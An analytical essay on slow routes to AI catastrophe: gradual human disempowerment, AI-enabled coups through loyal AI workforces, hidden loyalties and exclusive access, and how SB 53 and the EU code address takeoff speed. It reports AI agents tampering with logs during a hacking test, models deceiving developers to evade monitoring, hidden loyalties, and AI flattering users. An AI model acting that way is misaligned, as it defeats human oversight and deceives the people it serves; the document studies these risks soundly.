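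Governments have often extended rights to people whose cooperation they needed. An economy that depends on skilled workers gives even an authoritarian government a reason to pay for schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. They contrast such economies with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A ruler who doesn't depend on taxpayers can ignore most of them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Profits from AI could have the same effect as oil revenue. Automating the police and army would also remove an old check on governments, people's ability to refuse orders.

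The comparison with oil is the best historical evidence in the paper, but it has exceptions such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can apparently outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for several decades.

### A worked example with labour's share of income

Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20% over 30 years, or about 1.3 percentage points a year. Suppose also that the economy grows by 5% a year, and the government taxes pay at 30% and capital income at 15%. These figures are invented, apart from the initial 60%. Total income in year 0 is 100.

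| Year | Labour's share of income | Total pay | Tax revenue as a share of income | Part of tax revenue that comes from pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 24% | 75% |
| 10 | 47% | 76 | 22% | 64% |
| 20 | 33% | 88 | 20% | 50% |
| 30 | 20% | 86 | 18% | 33% |

The government could keep its revenue at 24% of income by raising the tax on capital to 22.5%. It would then get three quarters of its revenue from the owners of capital, whereas it used to get three quarters from workers. If a large AI company threatened to move abroad, ministers would have to take the threat seriously. A decline in schools would cost the treasury much less than before.

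Workers would also lose bargaining power. In year 0, a general strike would stop almost everything, because the machines need people to run them. By year 30, most production might carry on without them. (Labour's share of income is only a rough guide to this. If the remaining workers did something that nobody could automate and everything else depended on, they could still demand a great deal.)

No single year in this example looks like an emergency. Total pay rises for the first 24 years, to about one and a half times its original level, then slips slightly. People are unlikely to riot over a statistic while they are getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model with a similar pattern, in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete.

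People could still notice the loss. Labour's share would fall by more than 5 points in a four-year term of government, after a century of stability, and economists would be arguing about it long before year 10. The example therefore shows that people might understand what was happening and keep putting off a response until they had less power to insist on one.

### How the losses could reinforce one another

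Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to give everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would come to depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected people from AI propaganda would gain a lot of control over what they could read.

Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politics and culture. The tobacco industry influenced both for decades, even though it needed human customers and employees. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a feedback loop within government. Officials come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay, so they delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, get worse at it, and eventually can't challenge the systems they delegated to.

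The loss of human influence does not have to be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove the usual ways of regaining it. Terrible regimes have eventually fallen partly because they needed their people, who could rebel, desert or starve and leave nobody to run the state. A state with automated industry and police wouldn't have that weakness, and it might predict a protest and stop it before it began. A country that kept people in charge could also fall behind its rivals.

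In the worst version of this scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because it requires every government and every wealthy owner to let this happen for years in a world that has become enormously productive.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

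Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer believe official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

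In Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, a catastrophe starts from one superintelligence, spreads through almost every system at once and accelerates unchecked. In her accumulative hypothesis, it starts from many AI systems, spreads along particular connections and builds up as each disruption makes the next harder to absorb.

Both accounts describe gradual failures, but of very different kinds. In Kasirzadeh's account, institutions break down. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions may work well, with low crime and rapid growth, while people lose control of what those institutions are for. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe also needs a trigger and relies heavily on deliberate misuse, while the other needs neither. A government would look for signs of the first by counting events such as cyberattacks and market panics, and for signs of the second by measuring labour's share of income or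 the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. Covid does show how quickly trouble can spread, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it doesn't support the disputed claim that a collapse would be irreversible.

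### Whether owners and voters would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed criticism of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts that wages could disappear but points out that somebody will still own the AI. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, cheap copying could drive those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax what was left. On this view, wealth would become extremely concentrated, but it would stay in human hands. (What a few people might do with such power is a separate danger.)

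Kulveit replied that legal ownership may not bring control. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and it is hard to buy a share of everything when new industries keep replacing old ones. His paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. He also mentioned Britain's tax office, which collects money in the King's name though he has hardly any say in how the government spends it.

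Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power through quiet, gradual change. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. This is a good objection because it suggests that people with real power notice when they are losing it, and that taking it from them would look more like the violent takeovers in other scenarios.

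The argument about voters is similar. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. He wanted one concrete story, plausible at every step, in which AI ends up with power rather than shareholders or dictators. Kulveit and colleagues describe general pressures but don't provide such a story.

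A lot depends on how strong those pressures are. Suppose two countries start with equal output. One lets AI decide everything and grows by 6% a year, while the other keeps people in charge of major decisions and grows by 5%. After 30 years, the second country still has 43% of their combined output. If the first grows by 10% a year instead, the second country's share falls to 20%. With a small gap in growth, a country could keep people in charge indefinitely, but with a large one it might have to choose between human control and its own security. Nobody has measured the gap, and it could easily differ between a tax office and an air force.

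### Whether AI would warn people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where things were heading. The heads of a few governments and AI companies would have extremely capable advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and these leaders would have every reason to act. The critic therefore thinks the disempowerment of *all* humans is unlikely unless AI is misaligned, and guesses that it is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

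The same critic then tries arguing the other side and finds the case "more convincing than I expected". People often prefer flattery to bad news, so companies might sell AI that plays down the danger, and governments might prefer AI that justifies what they were already doing. AI could be truthful when customers can check its answers but misleading about the distant future, where they can't.

One LessWrong commenter made the related argument that an assistant that follows its user's preferences won't supply wisdom the user doesn't have, which he called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If someone would rather not question their beliefs or cause trouble, a faithful assistant will respect that, even if it ends badly for them. A developer could build an assistant that pushes people to be wiser, but then the developer would be steering them.

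Relying on AI advice could also make people worse at judging it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let language models form their opinions may become less able to reason independently. It recommends that AI offer several options instead of a single answer and help only people who opt in.

Still, advice doesn't have to reach everybody to help. If a tenth of voters and shareholders took the warnings seriously, they could campaign, sue and form parties, as other minorities have done. Such advice doesn't guarantee safety, but anyone who thinks the drift is likely has to explain why nearly everyone would ignore a clear warning available on their phone.

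### Past automation and resistance to it

Machines have been replacing human work for more than two centuries, and people in industrial countries have mostly ended up richer and with more political rights. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know what to calculate. AI might eventually do the remaining tasks too, leaving people no other work to move into.

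That answer is reasonable, but it makes the whole argument depend on AI that doesn't exist yet. Labour's share of income stayed stable through a century that included electrification and the computer. The historical record supports the critics until that share starts a long decline.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for leaving out resistance, so that nearly every feedback makes matters worse while people mostly look on. Workers have resisted new technology before. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the power looms that threatened their jobs, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled people, who may be better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the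 United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of human influence unlikely.

He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. People frightened by a prediction of disempowerment might then prevent it, making the prediction false.

This corrects a weakness in both accounts, but it is only partly reassuring. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, and the looms stayed. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and entrench the existing order, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. Timing also matters, since a strike that would be a serious threat in year 5 of the worked example might be a nuisance in year 30.

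### Whether it would be an existential catastrophe

Even a complete loss of influence might not be a disaster. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost power this way, and few people now regret it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that people are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement.

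The aristocrats, however, lost power to other people, who had many of the same needs. If humanity lost power to AI systems that didn't care about it, no such shared needs would protect human interests. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but no longer direct events, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't secure food or basic freedoms. There is much less evidence for absolute disempowerment. But if people could never regain control, relative disempowerment would also count as a catastrophe in the sense used here, which includes a lasting loss of control.

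Estimates of the probability are nearly useless because nobody has collected data on how quickly influence moves from people to machines. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, and expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. One commenter on LessWrong gave about 40% to a broader group of outcomes that included extreme concentration of power. The critic who thought universal disempowerment ten times less likely than other catastrophes was also guessing.

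### Today's AI, steady progress and delay

A plateau in AI progress would probably stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That process requires AI that competes with people in almost every role, including the roles displaced workers would move into, and the systems of 2026 still need people for a great deal. Companies would keep finding uses for existing models for years, so labour's share of income might fall somewhat. But governments would still have to bargain with people as long as the economy and the army couldn't run without them.

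Kasirzadeh's route needs much less progress in AI. People can already use AI to make deepfakes, watch crowds and break into computers, and these uses could spread without any better models. Her full scenario assumes more capable systems, since its AI in 2040 maintains and improves itself and leaves few new jobs for people. A plateau would also give societies time to adapt to existing uses, as they slowly did to spam. The accumulative danger would remain, but it would be smaller than with steady progress.

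Both accounts were written with steady AI progress in mind. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi compares gradual disempowerment to a slow takeoff, which is gradual only compared with the usual scenario. Good evidence against a fast takeoff therefore does almost nothing to rule out gradual disempowerment.

A slower pace could even make the problem harder in one respect. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 20% in 5 years, total pay would drop sharply and the issue would dominate the next election. If the same fall took 30 years, there would be time for seven elections, but a generation could also grow up thinking it normal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects the extra time to help, because people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to solve it. That seems right if they act in the first decade or so, while the government still gets most of its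 revenue from their work.

If highly capable AI arrives decades from now, people keep that bargaining power for longer. They could use it to spread capital ownership or write protections into constitutions before any government could function without its people. Norway's experience suggests that institutions built early can survive a change in the source of government revenue.

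## Concentration of power through AI

The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone planning it, but a president, a general or the head of an AI company could also use the same automation deliberately to take or keep power. Rulers have always needed many other people to cooperate with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, identifies three ways AI could remove that need: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

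### Why seizing power has taken many people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson began explaining the argument to Filan (2025) by describing how coups work without AI. In a military coup, officers seize important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with supporters. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

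A tenth of the army may be enough to carry out a military coup if the rest don't know what their colleagues think. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Governing afterwards takes far more people. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country.

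Needing many helpers also makes a plot easier to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who receives an illegal order has a 5% chance of exposing it. If the plan needs 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it needs 10 people, the chance is about 60%. Real people watch what others do before deciding, so the difference would probably be smaller. AI could make a plot much more likely to succeed just by reducing the number of people who have to agree to it.

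### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A leader who wants to abuse the state today has to give officials and soldiers a reason to cooperate. Davidson thinks this restrains even leaders who already have a lot of power, because their supporters have ethical standards and need a justification they can believe. AI systems that simply followed instructions would not need one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same point about surveillance, arguing that a totalitarian government could use AI to monitor everyone without recruiting millions of willing officials.

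The army is the extreme case. Davidson expects that a US president attempting an executive coup would get little help from today's soldiers, who are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. He thinks that if robots could fully replace soldiers, current law might allow the government to program the robots to obey only the president.

Concentrating power through AI doesn't require a fast takeoff. A government could automate its tax inspections this decade and its border patrols the next, for ordinary reasons such as cost. The dangerous step might come long afterwards, when a new leader inherits these systems and changes whose orders they follow. That step could be quick even if the automation had taken 20 years.

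Governments are spending money on military automation. *US military to be an 'AI-first' fighting force* (Jacobs) reports that the Pentagon has requested $54 billion to develop autonomous weapons and says more than a million people in the department have used its AI platform. These figures show that the military wants AI, but they are little help in estimating how soon it could do without soldiers, and the people using the platform still have jobs.

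Slow automation also gives people a chance to object. Officers and legislators can insist on rules while the army still depends on humans, and they have an interest in doing so. A fast takeoff would be worse because a leader might be able to replace most of the people who could refuse orders before anyone passes a law about it.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it serves a particular person's interests without its users or inspectors knowing. It would behave normally until it had an opportunity to help that person gain power. This resembles a misaligned AI that behaves well until it can take over, except that someone gave the system this aim on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the head of the project that built them, who would not need to hold any public office.

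Filan suggested that a plotter would need nearly all the AI systems to be loyal to them. Davidson replied that 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Singh makes the same point about soldiers.

His reply complicates an obvious safeguard, buying AI systems from several companies. Suppose each supplier has an independent 2% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. An army with one supplier then has a 2% chance of being entirely compromised. An army with five equal suppliers has nearly a 10% chance that at least one is compromised, though usually only a fifth of its systems would be affected. The second army is much safer than the first if the remaining systems would resist a coup, but in more danger if they would stand aside. Whether it is safe for an AI system to stay out of politics therefore depends on what the other systems do.

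A hidden loyalty could also work without a fast takeoff, as long as the AI is good enough to recognise its opportunity and people trust it with something important. Slower progress would give inspectors longer to work out how to find such loyalties, and would give more employees time to leave the company and talk. Hidden loyalties are still the most speculative of the three mechanisms, because they combine a technical problem with a conspiracy.

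### Exclusive access

The third mechanism depends most on speed. A small group might control AI that is far better than anyone else's and use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattacks. Davidson says that in an executive coup, a leader who had such AI and could deny it to the courts and the opposition would have a large advantage in the long political struggle that usually follows.

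If an AI company stays the same number of months behind a rival, it falls further behind in capability as progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends this to whole economies, so a country with a small initial lead could end up far richer than a rival on the same growth path. But Kokotajlo's correction still applies, because faster copying would probably shorten the lag.

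The summary of the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists the speed of AI improvement as one of several risk factors, alongside automated AI research and how transparent AI development is.

Access can also be exclusive because of a decision to restrict it rather than a technical lead. OpenAI, for example, limited access to Astra's cyber tools to keep them from hackers, but this also left a dangerous capability with very few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing the most advanced systems among several groups that can check one another. That seems sensible for an AI that gives strategic advice, but sharing one that breaks into computers is harder because each new user could leak it.

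*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the concern that companies could use AI internally to gain abilities associated with states, such as intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without any democratic checks. It also describes how power could shift to a company unintentionally, if a government comes to depend on the company's AI for critical operations. This dependence could develop whether AI progress is fast or slow.

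### What competition protects against

David Sacks made the main opposing argument in August 2025. In a post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he praised the rivalry among five major American AI companies and said it had so far prevented a monopoly that "vests all power and control in a single entity". He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a "balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. Sacks also thought open models would supply 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost.

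This is a good argument against the concern about exclusive access. If Sacks is right, a president with the best model would face judges, journalists and opposition politicians whose models were nearly as good. Competition also helps somewhat with hidden loyalties, because rival companies would have a reason to expose them. It helps much less against a loyal AI workforce. A leader could form an obedient army with AI no better than everyone else's, as long as it followed orders and controlled the weapons. Journalists with equally capable models would still have no weapons of their own.

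Sacks thought that the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power" and that competition would make it harder to bring about. His example was the Twitter Files, internal documents from the social network that he believed showed content moderation turning into government censorship. Such a marriage does not require an AI takeoff, since his example involves a social network removing posts.

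Sacks has since repeated this fear. In May 2026, Benzinga quoted him as saying that the biggest danger was that government would use AI "to surveil us, control us, censor us", which he considered more credible than rogue superintelligence. A month later, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks thought nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He imagined a central government AI that could rewrite history and make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour.

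President Trump said the same day that he would meet AI companies to discuss a "partnership" with the public, and officials had already talked to executives about the government acquiring shares. Sanders sees public ownership as a way to block decisions that would harm people. He and Sacks may both be right. A share in the companies would help a government that answers to voters restrain them, but an unaccountable government could use it to abuse its power.

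### One government and many suppliers

When Sacks wrote his post, the competing companies already shared a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The events that followed are the best available test of whether competition among companies limits a government that buys from all of them.

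Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before, according to Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies for "lawful operational use", and Oracle became the eighth.

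Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, on why the department made deals with several companies. When one partner didn't want to work on the department's terms, he said, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers". Competition therefore made it easier for the government to get around a supplier's refusal. If one company turns down an order on principle but seven others will take it, the main effect is that the company loses the business.

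Customers also influence how often a model refuses. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) used a lawsuit to obtain records, which show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon may have had an innocent reason, since ordinary chatbots often refuse to answer questions about weapons that a military analyst has to ask. But a model that rarely refuses would also be less likely to refuse an illegal order.

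The other companies kept some conditions. A person familiar with one of the May agreements told reporters that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. OpenAI says it rules out domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts doubt these promises mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

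Anthropic had some leverage, mainly because competition had been weak. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Anthropic's models were the first on the military's classified networks, and that in October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. As rivals catch up, a supplier's refusal will probably matter less.

The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Michael said that the US military's rules and policies could not be left to one company. In a democracy, an elected government makes such decisions, and nobody elected Amodei. A company with a veto over how an army fights would itself be a worrying concentration of power. But this argument assumes that the government obeys the law and that somebody other than its leader decides what the law permits, and an executive coup would soon end both conditions. Amodei also objected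 that existing law leaves gaps, such as surveillance using data the government can buy commercially.

Courts have divided over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a Californian judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They were concerned instead that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

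The government could now use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). As long as the ruling stands, a company that insists on limits risks losing its contract, and the Pentagon can also stop other contractors from using the company's products in defence work.

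Whoever trains a model has a lot of control over what it will and won't do. The judges were worried about this control, which also makes hidden loyalties possible. It can restrain a lawless government, but a lawless company could abuse it.

### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to enforce rules against helping with coups and auditors to look for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, though it was trying to escape one company's conditions rather than prevent a coup. Using several suppliers protects against a supplier with secret plans, but not against the customer. An army with systems from eight companies would still serve one person if all the systems took orders from that person.

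A more direct safeguard would be military AI that refuses clearly illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. This would help most against an abrupt seizure of power and less against an executive coup, in which the leader changes the law along the way and most steps may be legal. An AI that always followed the law would follow the new law too. Keeping people in positions where they can refuse avoids some of this difficulty but gives up part of the speed and savings that made automation attractive.

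There are good reasons to doubt that such coups are likely. Davidson accepts that mature democracies have been very resistant to military coups, and that even executive coups are rare. Existing AI can't run an army or a civil service. Anyone planning to rule through AI would have to trust it completely, because few human subordinates would be left to notice if it was pursuing its own aims. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and accidentally hand power to a misaligned system.

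Most dictatorships would not count as a catastrophe here, because they would not cause a lasting loss of human control. One that could never be removed would do so for nearly everybody, even though a few people would still be in control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that a small group might use AI to lock in its position permanently. Nobody knows how likely that is, but some elected leaders already dismantle the checks on their power, and AI would only have to make it easier for them to finish.

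### If progress stops, continues or takes decades

A permanent plateau would block most of this route. Robots could not replace enough soldiers, and open models would gradually catch up with the best closed ones, making access to top capabilities less exclusive. Surveillance would still be a danger, because existing models can read and sort enormous numbers of messages, work that once needed a large staff of informers and clerks. A plateau would therefore do less to reduce surveillance, the danger Sacks fears most, than to reduce the dangers he dismissed.

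Steady AI progress makes an exclusive lead less likely, which should reassure anyone worried mainly about one company or one AI dominating the world. But it does little to prevent a political leader from replacing officials and soldiers with AI over 10 or 20 years. It may even make the replacement easier to accept, because each purchase looks like an ordinary upgrade.

If highly capable AI is decades away, legislatures have time to decide whom military AI must obey while armies still depend on soldiers who can refuse orders. How much the delay helps depends on the quality of a country's government, however. A country that lost its independent courts in the 2030s would have nobody left to write those rules when military robots arrived in the 2050s.

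## Which policies depend on the speed of progress

The slowdown argument concludes that lower risk justifies less regulation. That conclusion can be wrong even if the rest of the argument is right, because evidence against a fast takeoff weakens the case only for rules meant to deal with one. California and the European Union both finished rules for frontier AI within two months of Sacks's post, and the texts show which dangers the drafters had in mind.

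### What the rules in force cover

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, seven weeks after the post. The governor had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and convened a working group to advise him. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group prioritized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 is an attempt to turn that advice into law.

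The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
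- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The legislature doesn't mention takeoff or an intelligence explosion in this definition or in its stated reasons for the law. In those reasons, it calls the frontier of AI "rapidly evolving", but the dangers it names are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Someone certain that takeoff would be slow could support the law for the same reasons.

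The definition covers misuse well, and it covers misaligned AI that causes one large disaster, but it hardly covers slower routes to catastrophe. If AI systems caused a hundred separate losses of $100 million each, the total would be $10 billion, but no single loss would reach the threshold. A gradual loss of human influence might involve no incident at all. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not apply to a president who legally replaced soldiers with obedient robots. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that New York's RAISE Act, while still a bill, counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which made the bill narrower in that respect.

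Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The risks are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fast takeoff isn't one of them, and developers must assess all four whatever they believe about the pace of progress.

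The code also has a broader list of systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the list includes risks to public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, with harm to democratic processes as one example. That wording could cover parts of the slower routes. But the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to companies that provide models, not to the AI systems that others build with them, so a ministry that replaced its officials with AI would have no duties under it.

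The rules have gaps even for sudden events. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident on its list require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 physically hurt nobody. It would probably have to count as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, but during a test of their hacking skills, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may handle such events poorly, and that the EU's reporting duty has important limits too.

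### Which measures need a fast takeoff

An emergency power to halt AI training is useful mainly if takeoff is fast. Legislators can't debate and pass a law during a takeoff that lasts six weeks, so somebody needs the authority beforehand. If takeoff lasts six years, legislators can create the power when they see a need for it. The case for limiting automated AI research depends even more directly on speed, because the main purpose of the limits is to stop AI systems from rapidly improving one another. If that process would stall anyway, the limits mostly slow down useful research.

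| Measure | Main reason for it | If a fast takeoff looks very unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency pauses | Governments can't legislate within weeks | Much weaker case |
| Limits on automated AI research | AI could improve itself faster than people can respond | Much weaker case |
| Incident reporting | Developers and officials learn from failures | Stronger case, with more time to apply the lessons |
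| Safeguards against weapons misuse | Some models can help attackers | Little change |
| Outside testing | Developers have an interest in how their models score | Little change |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees see problems that companies hide | Little change |

The first two measures would still have some uses without a fast takeoff. The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of a reported jailbreak, when no takeoff was under way. Developers should also check AI-written research for errors or sabotage however fast AI progresses. But anyone who supports these measures mainly because they fear an intelligence explosion should support them less if good evidence shows that one isn't coming.

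Evidence that a fast takeoff is less likely can make one policy less valuable and another more valuable, as some invented figures show. Suppose an emergency power would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in a fast takeoff and by half a point otherwise. Incident reporting would cut it by half a point in a fast takeoff, because there would be little time to use the reports, and by 1.5 points otherwise. If a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, the emergency power reduces the overall risk by 3.35 points and incident reporting reduces it by 1.2. If the chance of a fast takeoff falls to 5%, the emergency power reduces the overall risk by only about 1 point, while incident reporting reduces it by 1.45.

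SB 53's timetable is much better suited to a slow takeoff than a fast one, so it makes little sense to cite slow progress as a reason to repeal the law. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A two-month takeoff could begin and end between two summaries. Developers have to review their safety frameworks only once a year, and a state department will recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year.

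### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a better case than Sacks or Krishnan for lighter rules. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their argument doesn't depend on AI models being disappointing. They distinguish inventing AI methods from using them and think the risks come mainly from use, so they say the argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up."

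One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" were ones doctors had already found. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

Adoption can also be slow where safety isn't the obstacle. Electric power barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they saw much benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

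If AI spreads this slowly, people can learn from small failures before they trust it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail in minor jobs, and that its owner would then shut it down and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero.

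They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose "nonproliferation", which tries to limit who can get powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If most products relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could expose all the products built on it, as flaws in Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

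They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or for stealing passwords. Email filters and browser warnings avoid this problem because they work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

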